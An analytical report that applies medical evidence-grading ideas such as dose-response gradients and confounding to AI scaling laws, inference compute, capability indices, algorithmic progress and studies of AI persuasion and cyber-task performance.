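Reviewers rate evidence up for a dose-response gradient because nobody assigned the dose. Doll and Hill, for example, had to study people who had already chosen how much to smoke. AI researchers decide how much compute each model gets, and they have trained hundreds of models to see what different amounts do. The results look like an unusually clean gradient, but the reason for rating up doesn't apply because the researchers assigned the dose.

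### How a scaling-law experiment works

Developers train a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large collection of text. The model gives every possible token a probability. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. A model with a loss of 2 typically gives the right token a probability of about e⁻², or 13.5%.

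In a scaling-law experiment, researchers train the same architecture (the model's basic design) many times. For each run they choose N, the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and D, the number of tokens of text. These determine the training compute C, about 6ND operations. The researchers then fit a formula to the losses.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. The models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the training text ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. When compute was the only limit and they divided it in the best way, the loss followed a power law:

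L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here C₀ is a constant. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or 0.89, which is an 11% cut. Halving the loss therefore takes about a million times more compute. The shape of the model mattered much less than its size. A wide model with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrower one with 48 layers and a similar number of parameters.

Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, corrected these results. They trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and fitted a formula with separate terms for model size and text:

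L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is an estimate of the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, since nobody can fully predict what people will write. Kaplan and colleagues' formula has no such term, though they recognised that the loss must level off eventually.

For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of text, the last two terms are about 0.08 and 0.16, which gives a loss of 1.94. If developers use ten times as much compute by increasing N and D about 3.2-fold each, the loss falls to 1.86. The part above 1.69 shrinks by nearly 30%, but the whole loss falls by only 4%. The typical probability the model gives the right token rises from 14.4% to 15.5%.

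The two groups also disagreed about how to use extra compute. For a tenfold increase, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times more text, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both equally. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which controls how much the model's parameters change at each point in training. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every model and measured losses partway through it. A model scores worse partway through a long schedule than at the end of a short one, so training on less text looked less effective than it was.

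Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training two models with 10²¹ FLOP each. The one with 2.80 billion parameters reached a lower loss than the one with 4.74 billion. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, with as much compute as Gopher, an earlier model four times its size. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. The second comparison is less controlled, because Chinchilla also had a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and a slightly different mix of text. Still, the two results suggest that the amount of compute doesn't fully describe the dose, much as the weekly amount of a drug doesn't without the number of tablets per day.

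### How well the laws have held

Later researchers criticised Hoffmann and colleagues' work for wide confidence intervals and inconsistencies between its methods. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) also found that the published parameter counts differed by up to 15.2% from the counts that a standard formula gives for the same models. When they refitted the scaling law with three versions of the counts, none of its five constants changed significantly, and the best ratio stayed at about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They then deliberately distorted the counts. Multiplying all of them by a constant left the ratio steady as compute grew, but adding a constant to all of them made it change with compute.

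A stricter test is to predict the loss of models that were not used in the fit. *InfoLaw* (2026) did this for language models with up to 7 billion parameters and for new mixtures of training text, with an average error of 0.15% and a maximum of 0.96%. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a law to models of particle-physics data, then trained five more with up to 113 times as much compute as any model in the fit. The largest error in predicted loss was 0.66%.

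These percentages make the errors look smaller than they are, at least for language. If ten times the compute lowers the total loss by only 4%, an error of 1% is a quarter of the effect. An average error of 0.15% is still small compared with that effect.

Not all the evidence is favourable. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes an earlier literature survey that found published estimates hard to reproduce and those from small models unreliable. The paper itself concludes, more optimistically, that careful tuning reveals scaling laws even in models with a few million parameters, although researchers must extrapolate them with care.

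Kaplan and colleagues had no theory to explain their laws. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) offer one for models limited by the amount of text. They calculate the exponent from two properties of language: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the context gets longer. They fit nothing to the training runs, and the result closely matches the exponents they measured on two collections of text. This is stronger than a mechanism proposed after the fact, because the calculated exponent could have failed to match.

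### Why there is nothing to rate up

Fisher suspected that smokers differed from non-smokers before they started smoking. Models can't differ in this way, because they don't exist before researchers choose their dose. Their parameters start as random numbers, and Kaplan and colleagues estimated that different random starts change the loss by only about 0.02. So although researchers don't usually assign compute at random, their assignment protects against confounding by pre-existing differences, as randomisation does in a trial.

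Evidence of this kind should therefore start at high certainty, so a reviewer doesn't need to rate it up for a dose-response gradient. The remaining risk of bias comes from the experimenters' own choices. A setting that suits large doses better than small ones, as the learning-rate schedule did, can distort the curve even though the researchers assigned every dose.

The serious weakness is indirectness. Loss is a surrogate outcome, like bone density in a study of fractures. People who worry about AI want to know whether more compute will produce a model that can break into a bank, and they can't learn that from a loss of 1.86. Kaplan and colleagues themselves listed as an open question whether continued improvement in loss leads to improvement on relevant language tasks, and warned that smooth gains in loss might hide what look like qualitative changes in ability.

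### From loss to abilities

In 2022 Wei and colleagues reported that some abilities seem to appear suddenly. According to *Emergence* (2025), they called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) lists multi-digit arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian among their examples. Models scored no better than chance on these tasks until they reached a certain size, then improved rapidly. In 2022 Ganguli and colleagues also argued that dangerous abilities might arrive without warning.

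Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that some of these jumps come from how researchers score the tasks, and disappear when the score is continuous. The invented figures below show how this can happen. Suppose a model's error rate on each step of a task halves with every tenfold increase in compute after the first, all steps are equally hard, and a mistake on any step means the whole task is failed.

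| Training compute | Success on one step | Success on all of 5 steps | Success on all of 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 8% | Below 0.01% |
| 10 | 80% | 33% | 0.08% |
| 100 | 90% | 59% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 77% | 19% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 88% | 44% |
| 100,000 | 98.75% | 94% | 67% |

A tester who made 100 attempts at the 32-step task would probably see no successes at the first two levels of compute and might conclude that the model lacked the ability. The ability would then seem to emerge at higher levels of compute, although the model had improved steadily on every step.

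Scoring each step separately would have revealed the progress early, which supports Schaeffer's reply. But if the task is a cyberattack, the victim cares most about whether the attacker completes all 32 steps, and the chance of that stays near zero before climbing. The per-step score is useful as an early warning, but it doesn't prove that the sharp rise in full completions is an illusion.

The example also assumes that no single step is much harder than the rest. If a model does 31 of the 32 steps perfectly but never manages the remaining one, it gets 97% of the available credit and always fails the task. Learning that one step would raise its success rate from 0% to 100%.

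Some changes during training are also abrupt on a continuous scale. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes work by Olsson and colleagues on 34 transformers. After training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, every model with more than one layer suddenly became much better at using earlier text to predict what follows. The researchers measured this ability in the same units as loss, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the jump. The review also describes the view that a model stays at chance on a hard task until its loss falls below a critical value, after which its score rises steadily.

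Researchers often forecast test scores in two steps, as in *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025). They predict loss from compute with a power law, then convert loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve whose lowest level is the score from guessing. If every model so far has scored at chance, the data contain almost no information about where the curve will start to rise.

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) tested a more direct forecast, from compute to accuracy. It fitted a curve to smaller runs and predicted the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times more compute, with an average error below 3 percentage points. However, the fit left out noisy results from runs that scored less than 5 points above chance. The test therefore supports forecasts for abilities that models have already begun to show, but it wasn't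 designed to predict when a missing ability will appear.

Averages also hide differences between tasks. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that scores on some tasks rise steadily with scale, while others level off or fall. Their neural network predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for an S-shaped formula. The more flexible method did better because no simple family of curves fits all the tasks.

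One reason for the mismatch is that loss depends on the probability of the right token, while a model that always outputs its most probable token answers correctly only if the right token ranks first. If the right token's probability rises from 10% to 30% while another token stays at 40%, the loss falls a lot but the answer is still wrong. A further small rise could make the answer right. *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (Yue, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scaling law for this ranking and uses it to explain why some abilities appear suddenly.

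The direction of a trend can depend on how developers use compute. Earlier work found that larger models gave more false answers on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. But Chinchilla, trained with the same compute as Gopher on more text and with fewer parameters, scored 43.6% without worked examples, compared with Gopher's 29.5%.

### Inference compute as a second dose

Developers also use compute after training. A model that can write more tokens while it works on a problem has more room to plan, try things and correct mistakes. Researchers can vary this inference compute within one model, much as a crossover trial gives each patient every dose in turn, so the model's size, training text and design are the same at every dose.

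In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) studied six models from Anthropic and OpenAI at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. They gave the models budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per task, 10 to 1,000 times the usual amount, and also reused AISI's results on cyber tasks. Larger budgets substantially raised scores in cybersecurity, advanced mathematics and command-line work. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget.

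When the testers told a model whether each answer was right, the run ended at the first correct answer. A higher budget could therefore add successes but not remove any, so the curve could not have fallen, and only the size of the rise is informative. Part of that rise comes from extra guesses. A model with a 10% chance on each independent attempt has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. This gain from guessing is relevant to real attacks if an attacker could also tell whether an attempt had worked and try again.

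AISI's most relevant test for dangerous abilities is The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that all the models kept making progress as their token budgets grew, and that none finished the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens.

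These results roughly fit the arithmetic in the table. If Mythos Preview had a 96.3% chance of passing each step and stopped at its first failure, it would complete 30% of attacks and average about 18 steps. Its actual average of 22 suggests that some later steps were harder than earlier ones.

On a set of narrower hacking tasks, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Raising the budget from 10 to 50 million tokens let models solve about another 8% of the tasks. So going from 25 to 50 million tokens helps about as much as going from 1 to 2 million, but takes 25 times as many additional tokens. Even so, the average run with a 50-million-token limit cost only about $10.

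The token budget also changes how capable the best models appear. AISI estimated that the best current models had an 80% time horizon on narrow cyber tasks of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so the dose-response curve varies between models.

### When more reasoning lowers scores

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. In one, the model is told it has an apple and an orange, given some irrelevant statements about probability, and then asked how many fruits it has. The answer is always 2. Claude Opus 4 got nearly every question right with little reasoning, but only 85–90% with a lot.

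Gema and colleagues measured the effect of reasoning length in two ways, one like a trial and the other like an observational study. In the first, they asked for a set amount of reasoning. In the second, they set no amount, collected five answers to each question and compared the shorter answers with the longer ones. On questions with five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% as its answers got longer in the second comparison, but it showed no such pattern when the researchers set the amount.

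A model probably writes more when it is already going wrong, so a long answer is partly a symptom of the error. Fisher made the same kind of argument when he suggested that cancer might cause smoking, and here it is plausible. The controlled comparison may have understated the harm, because requests for more reasoning lengthened the answers only modestly, just as a trial can understate a drug's effect when patients don't take all their tablets. Opus 4 got worse in both comparisons, so the evidence that longer reasoning hurt it is much stronger.

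### Rating the two claims

GRADE's questions also apply to these experiments. The table shows ratings for the claim that more compute lowers loss, followed by three versions of the claim that more compute produces a particular ability.

| Claim | Starts at | Main reason for rating down | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| More training compute lowers loss, within the tested range | High | None serious | High |
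| More training compute raises average scores on ordinary tests | High | Inconsistency between tasks | Moderate |
| More training compute yields ability X, which existing models lack | High | Very serious indirectness | Low |
| More inference compute lets the best current models finish AISI's simulated attack | High | Imprecision, with few complete attacks | Moderate |

The first claim keeps its high rating because the experiments show the same direction of effect. A claim that tenfold compute always removes 30% of the loss above the floor would deserve a lower rating, since the fitted exponents differ between experiments and have been hard to reproduce.

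The claim about ability X drops two levels because the experiments measure loss instead of the ability, and usually in the wrong kind of model. They test fairly small models straight after training on text, whereas the worry concerns large models that developers have trained further and equipped with tools. A smooth loss curve doesn't justify restoring those levels, because a gradient in loss doesn't show how loss relates to ability.

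Direct tests narrow the gap only as far as they resemble the real situation. AISI's simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the evidence that more tokens would help a model attack a well-defended company is low-certainty at best. For training compute, researchers could raise the rating by testing every model in a controlled series on ability X itself, and by scoring each step to show progress before any model completes the whole task.

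## Do trends across released AI models count as a gradient?

In scaling-law experiments, researchers choose each model's compute and keep most other things fixed. Companies that release models change their methods, data and compute at the same time, so evidence from released models is observational and starts at low certainty. The trends on charts of these models rise steeply and fairly smoothly. Whether they can justify a higher rating depends largely on what the horizontal axis shows.

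### Two measures of AI progress

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index. It combines scores from many tests into one number, so people can compare models that never took the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They assume that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's capability C and the test's difficulty D:

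score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here α is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability, and a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted all the values together to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They left release dates and compute out of the fit, so the method doesn't force capability to rise with either.

The index has an arbitrary scale, on which Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between models have meaning. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 125.8 in one edition and 126.2 in a later one. GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, scores 167. The best score among ordinary models rose by about 6 points a year until early 2025. The best score among reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, has risen by about 14 points a year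 since September 2024.

The other series is METR's 50% time horizon. METR's table from January 2026 gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. METR later estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, but considers figures above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

The two series agree well. Ho and colleagues' capability estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. When Epoch launched its index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon, so 14 points a year would be a doubling about every four months. This agreement is a good sign that the two series measure something similar, but it can't show what caused the improvement, because they cover many of the same models, which improved for the same reasons. Fisher raised the same objection to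 repeated studies of smokers.

### Release date is not a dose

People usually plot both series against release date. A rise over time is not a dose-response gradient, because time itself does nothing to a model. The rise in lung cancer deaths over the years also fitted several explanations, and the number of cigarettes each person smoked was much more informative. Since 2023, developers have increased compute, training text, staff and spending together, and a chart against time can't separate their effects.

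Epoch also fits its trend lines only to models that held the highest score when they came out, 10 ordinary models and 13 reasoning models. Each had to outscore the one before it, so the lines could not have fallen. Scores vary widely even among models released around the same time. INTELLECT-1 scores 100 and OpenAI's o1 scores 143, though they came out less than three weeks apart in late 2024. Using only record-holders makes sense for tracking the best available models, but it removes the cases that could have contradicted a gradient.

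### Capability against training compute

Several researchers have put training compute on the horizontal axis instead. The simplest analysis, Denain's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, plots scores on a test of difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond) and a test of competition mathematics (MATH Level 5).

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They converted each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, into log-odds (the logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones). They then fitted:

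log-odds = constant + β × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The period effect accounts for what the whole field learned between one period and the next, and the developer effect accounts for lasting differences between companies. β therefore estimates what compute adds among models of similar age from the same developer.

Two other analyses used families of models that a developer trained in different sizes with the same methods. Ho and colleagues used three generations of Meta's Llama models. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) related the time horizon to compute within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families.

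| Analysis | Models | What tenfold more training compute goes with |
|---|---|---|
| Denain | Released models above 10²⁴ FLOP | 12 more points on GPQA Diamond |
| Denain | Released models | 17 more points on MATH Level 5, with much more scatter |
| Mertens and colleagues | All 809 | A rise from 30% to 49% on MMLU-Pro (β = 0.79) |
| Mertens and colleagues | 61 larger models from major developers | A rise from 30% to 41% (β = 0.47) |
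| Ho and colleagues | Llama families | 0.39 units of capability (GPT-4 to GPT-5 is 1.05) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 | A time horizon 2.8 times as long |

Every estimate is positive, but the fits are looser than they look in charts of the best models. In Mertens and colleagues' full sample, compute explained 32% of the variation in scores, and 47% remained unexplained after accounting for compute, period and developer. Whitfill and colleagues found that a single slope explained 91% of the variation within the model families they studied, but they estimated most of the time horizons from scores on other tests and measured the Llama models less carefully than METR normally does.

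Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied the best results instead of the average. For each amount of compute, they estimated the score that only 2% of fine-tuned open models exceed. They fitted this curve to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. On four of six tests, the share of newer models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On mathematics, newer models beat the curve more often, so the top scores at a given amount of compute had risen.

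This shows that the relation can hold from one generation to the next. But Zhang and colleagues used a curve that cannot slope downwards, so the smooth rise is partly assumed. Across all six tests, the curve missed its target share by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. Models that had not been fine-tuned often did not follow the trend, and some scored below models trained on less compute.

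### The missing doses

The largest developers seldom publish how much compute they used. According to a reply in the discussion under Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, compute figures are much scarcer for closed models, particularly recent ones. Mertens and colleagues knew of only one source that covered what they needed for large closed models, the website LifeArchitect.ai, and they describe its estimates as highly uncertain. None of the fits above includes a closed frontier model from 2026, so GPT-6 Astra has a performance score but no compute figure to plot it against.

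Estimates of training compute can differ a great deal. Mertens and colleagues put GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly 40 times the figure implied by two other sources. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes each new GPT model as roughly 100 times larger than the one before and calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern, which implies about 10²⁵ for GPT-4. tmychow writes in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* that GPT-4.5 used ten times as much as GPT-4, which would be about 10²⁶.

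An error of this size matters most among models with similar compute. In Mertens and colleagues' data, a model near the top of the range used 1,321 times as much compute as one near the bottom. Random errors, typically of a factor of two, would make a straight-line fit over that range only about a tenth too flat. Among frontier models whose true compute also differs by about a factor of two, the same errors would roughly halve the slope. Estimating a closed model's compute partly from its performance would also create some of the gradient.

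What to count as training compute has also become less clear. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* reports that pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, took 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers now also spend substantial compute on training models to reason, on generating artificial training text and on distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. A small distilled model may have taken little compute to train but depend on a teacher model that took a great deal.

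### Algorithmic progress as a confounder

Algorithmic progress means better methods that produce a more capable model with the same compute. Developers have increased compute and improved their methods over the same years, so their effects on capability are easy to confuse.

Suppose that capability depends on the logarithm of compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A:

capability = k × ln(C × A) + constant

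If capability rises by k for each unit increase in ln(compute × efficiency), and compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, then capability rises each year by k × (ln 5 + ln 3), or 2.71k. An analyst who knows only the compute attributes the whole gain to the yearly rise of 1.61 in ln(compute). The estimated effect is then 2.71k / 1.61, or about 1.7 times the true k. In general, the estimate is too large by a factor of 1 + ln a / ln c, where a and c are the yearly growth factors of efficiency and compute.

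| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Overstatement of compute's effect | True share of the gain due to compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 100% |
| 3 times | 1.7 | 59% |
| 6 times | 2.1 | 47% |
| 50 times | 3.4 | 29% |

The larger claim from the start of this report was that compute produced at least half of the improvement in AI models. On these assumptions, the claim is true only if efficiency grows no faster than compute, so it is true if efficiency grows threefold a year and false if it grows sixfold.

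Fivefold yearly growth in compute is realistic for frontier models, but growth in efficiency is hard to estimate. Ho and colleagues first estimated k from the Llama families, where the methods stayed the same. They then subtracted the part of each frontier model's capability that compute explained, and attributed the yearly rise in the rest to better algorithms. Their central estimate is that efficiency grows by a factor of 6 a year, with a range from 1 to 50. Most of the uncertainty comes from k. The estimate is 4 with the k from Llama 2 and 20 with the k from Llama 3.1, a difference they can't explain.

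Mertens and colleagues estimate that shared algorithmic progress multiplied effective compute by 7.5 between their first and last periods, whose midpoints are about 20 months apart. That is a factor of around 3.5 a year. But almost all the gain came between the first and second periods and none between the second and third, which doesn't look like steady progress.

They nevertheless conclude that scale explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. Between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the log-odds of a right answer rose by 2.5. Compute rose by 3.7 powers of ten, which at their slope of 0.79 predicts a gain of 2.9, more than the actual gain. Both the slope and the compute figure for GPT-4.5 are doubtful. With their own slope for larger models from major developers, 0.47, compute explains about 70% of the gain. If GPT-4.5 used 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 4 × 10²⁷, the original slope explains about two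 thirds. With both changes, compute explains about 40%. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai estimates and still found that scale contributed most, but its share depends heavily on the slope and the dose of compute.

### GPT-5 scored higher, probably with less compute

GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 show how strong this confounding can be. According to Epoch AI's September 2025 newsletter, GPT-5 was probably the first GPT model to use less training compute than its immediate predecessor, although the exact figures are uncertain. GPT-5 still scored 150 on the index, compared with 137.6 for GPT-4.5. OpenAI had taken a smaller model and focused on post-training, the stages after pre-training.

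One exception does not disprove a gradient, just as one heavy smoker who lives to 95 does not disprove that smoking is harmful. But GPT-5 is a more important exception than that smoker, because there are few frontier models and other developers adopted the same change in method.

The effect of that change can be roughly estimated from Ho and colleagues' scale, which puts GPT-4.5's capability at 2.09 and GPT-5's at 2.65. With k at 0.168, compute alone would have to rise 28-fold to produce this difference, or between 16-fold and 106-fold using the slopes of the individual Llama families. Ordinary algorithmic progress of 6-fold a year would have increased effective compute only 2.2-fold in the five months between the releases. Most of the gain must have come from something that raised scores much faster, and training the model to reason is the obvious candidate. Reasoning models also use more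 compute while they answer, which is a second dose that charts of training compute leave out. Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models from their main analysis for this reason.

The blogger tmychow used eight Llama 3 models, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, to predict how much GPT-4.5 should gain from ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as predicted. So pre-training compute probably still helped, but by early 2025 it was no longer the only thing that separated the best models from the rest.

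### Is effective compute the right dose?

A defender of the gradient can reply that better methods work like extra compute. The dose would then be effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and GPT-5 would have had a larger dose than GPT-4.5. This is reasonable in principle, since pharmacologists also consider how much of a drug reaches the blood, not just how much is in the tablet.

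The difficulty is that researchers often calculate efficiency from the capability they want to explain. Whitfill and colleagues do this to estimate algorithmic progress. A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold a year. In their model families, the horizon grew in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.454, so 3.3-fold growth requires about 14 times as much effective compute. If training compute grew about fourfold, better algorithms must account for the remaining factor of about 3.5 (confidence interval about 2 to 37).

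Inferring effective compute from the time horizon is a legitimate way to estimate algorithmic progress if capability depends on effective compute. The result can't also be evidence that capability rises with effective compute, because the method would assign a matching figure to any rise in the time horizon. If GPT-5 had scored far lower, the same method would have given it less effective compute and the curve would have fitted just as well. An epidemiologist could produce an equally perfect gradient by calculating how many "effective cigarettes" each group of smokers must have smoked to have its death rate.

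Researchers can avoid this circularity by measuring efficiency separately. They could train old and new methods with equal compute in small experiments, use the results to calculate the effective compute of a new large model, and predict its capability before testing it. Whitfill and colleagues do report one test that could have contradicted their theory. They found that the relation between compute and time horizon was roughly straight and similar in both families. They acknowledge that this result would also fit other theories, and that the line levels off somewhat for the largest models.

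Another defence is that algorithmic progress may be a result of compute, not a confounder. Researchers need compute to try out ideas, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* cites media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. If extra compute produces better algorithms, adjusting for algorithmic progress removes part of compute's effect from the estimate, much as adjusting for tar in the lungs would hide part of the harm from smoking.

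Some improvements also help only at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two such changes account for 88% of the efficiency gains it measured between 2017 and 2023. They are the switch from an older architecture (LSTMs) to transformers, and Hoffmann and colleagues' rebalancing of model size and training text. The gains from such a change can look like years of steady invention when developers are only using more compute with the same discovery.

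These arguments support a claim about an AI company's total compute, including its experiments. They don't justify treating a chart of each released model's training compute as evidence of a gradient, because GPT-5's training run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's, however much OpenAI spent on research. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that only compute limits algorithmic research, which they acknowledge is open to dispute. Researchers' ideas and better data matter too, and the same growing budgets pay for these as well as compute.

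### Laboratories as study sites

A gradient across AI developers could reflect ecological bias, because developers differ much as study sites do. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft's models used compute about 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers, and DeepSeek's about 2.3 times as efficiently. After adjusting for developer and period, they still found that models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much from their compute as models at the 10th.

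Comparing models from different companies can misstate the effect of compute. If the companies that can afford the most compute also hire the best engineers and buy the best data, capability will rise with compute across companies even if compute itself has little effect. Conversely, Microsoft specialised in small, efficient models, which flattens the gradient between companies and makes the effect of compute look smaller than it is.

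Comparisons within model families best address this concern, because each family comes from a single developer that used much the same methods throughout. Capability rose with compute within every Llama generation that Ho and colleagues examined, and the time horizon rose within both families that Whitfill and colleagues examined. In the studies of eggs and heart failure, by contrast, the gradient between studies often disappeared within individual studies. But these model families are a few years old, and their developers published enough to estimate the doses. Nobody outside the companies can make the same comparison for the closed models that currently lead.

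### Should reviewers rate the evidence up?

The other credibility questions are whether the gradient is consistent and whether indirect evidence supports it. In all the analyses, more compute goes with more capability, but estimates of how much differ by a factor of two or more. Mertens and colleagues' slope is 1.10 for smaller models from major developers and 0.47 for larger ones, which may mean that returns shrink with scale. The indirect evidence is strong, because Murad and colleagues accept a plausible mechanism as support for a gradient, and controlled scaling-law experiments show that more compute lowers a model's prediction error.

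There is a good case for rating up the evidence from released models whose compute is known, from low to moderate. These models cover many doses over several powers of ten, and the gradient appears within families, where the main confounder is roughly constant. The small number of families makes the exact slope uncertain but gives little reason to doubt that it is positive. A reviewer who regards each family as a small experiment by its developer would start at high instead and probably rate down one level because so few families have been studied, which also gives moderate.

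The case for rating up is much weaker for the claim that training compute produced at least half of the frontier's improvement since 2023. Murad and colleagues advise against rating up when a known confounder remains a serious concern. Algorithmic progress is such a confounder, and researchers have only narrowed it to between 1 and 50 times a year. At the low end of that range, compute produced all of the gain, and at the high end, less than a third. The estimate is too imprecise to show whether compute's share was above or below half, so the evidence should be rated down a level.

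| Claim | Starts at | Main reason for a change | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| More training compute made released models more capable, where the compute is known | Low | Rated up for a credible gradient | Moderate |
| Training compute produced at least half of the frontier's gain since 2023 | Low | Rated down for imprecision, and not rated up because of algorithmic progress | Very low |
| Among closed frontier models of 2026, those with more training compute are more capable | Low | Rated down twice for indirectness, because the evidence comes from older models with known doses | Very low |

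The older evidence makes it likely that compute still helps when other things are equal, so the last rating doesn't mean that the claim is probably false. But the newest models differ in other ways too, and a company with a better method may beat one with more compute, as GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5.

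## Do harms rise with the dose as well as abilities?

Higher test scores are not themselves harms, but people worry that models trained with more compute will also manipulate more, misbehave more or put more people out of work. Few researchers have measured such outcomes at several levels of compute, model size or exposure. The trial of novices in a biology laboratory, for example, compared AI with no AI, so it could not show a gradient. The studies that can show a gradient cover persuasion, professional work, misbehaviour by models, and jobs for young people.

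### Persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes, and rated it again. The researchers assigned people to models at random and compared their final ratings with those of a control group. The models' training compute differed by a factor of more than 10,000. Some were open models that the researchers tuned for conversation in the same way, while others, such as GPT-4.5, had undisclosed tuning by their developers.

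The table shows how much each change added to the shift in opinion. The last column converts the gain into compute, using the average slope across all models.

| Change | Added shift in points (95% interval) | Compute increase with the same predicted gain |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold compute, all models | 1.59 (1.07 to 2.13) | 10 times |
| Tenfold compute, uniformly tuned models | 1.83 (1.42 to 2.25) | |
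| Tenfold compute, developer-tuned models | 0.32 (−1.18 to 1.85) | |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies with a second model (open models) | 2.32 | 29 times |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 28 times |
| Newer tuning of GPT-4o, at about the same scale | 3.50 | 160 times |
| Tailoring the argument to the person | 0.43 | 2 times |

The conversions are rough. Given the uncertainty in the slope, the newer tuning of GPT-4o could have the same effect as using anywhere from 44 to 1,900 times as much compute. Even a 44-fold increase is more than most developers could manage in a year or two.

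Random assignment ensures that the people who talked to one model resembled those who talked to another. It doesn't rule out confounding in the gradient, because nobody assigned compute to models at random. The most obvious confounder is differences in tuning, and the slope remains when models are tuned uniformly. But the uniformly tuned models came from only two families, and the larger one, Llama 3, learned from about four times as much text as most of the Qwen 1.5 models, so some of the slope may reflect differences between the families. Among developer-tuned models, tuning still varies, and the gradient is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

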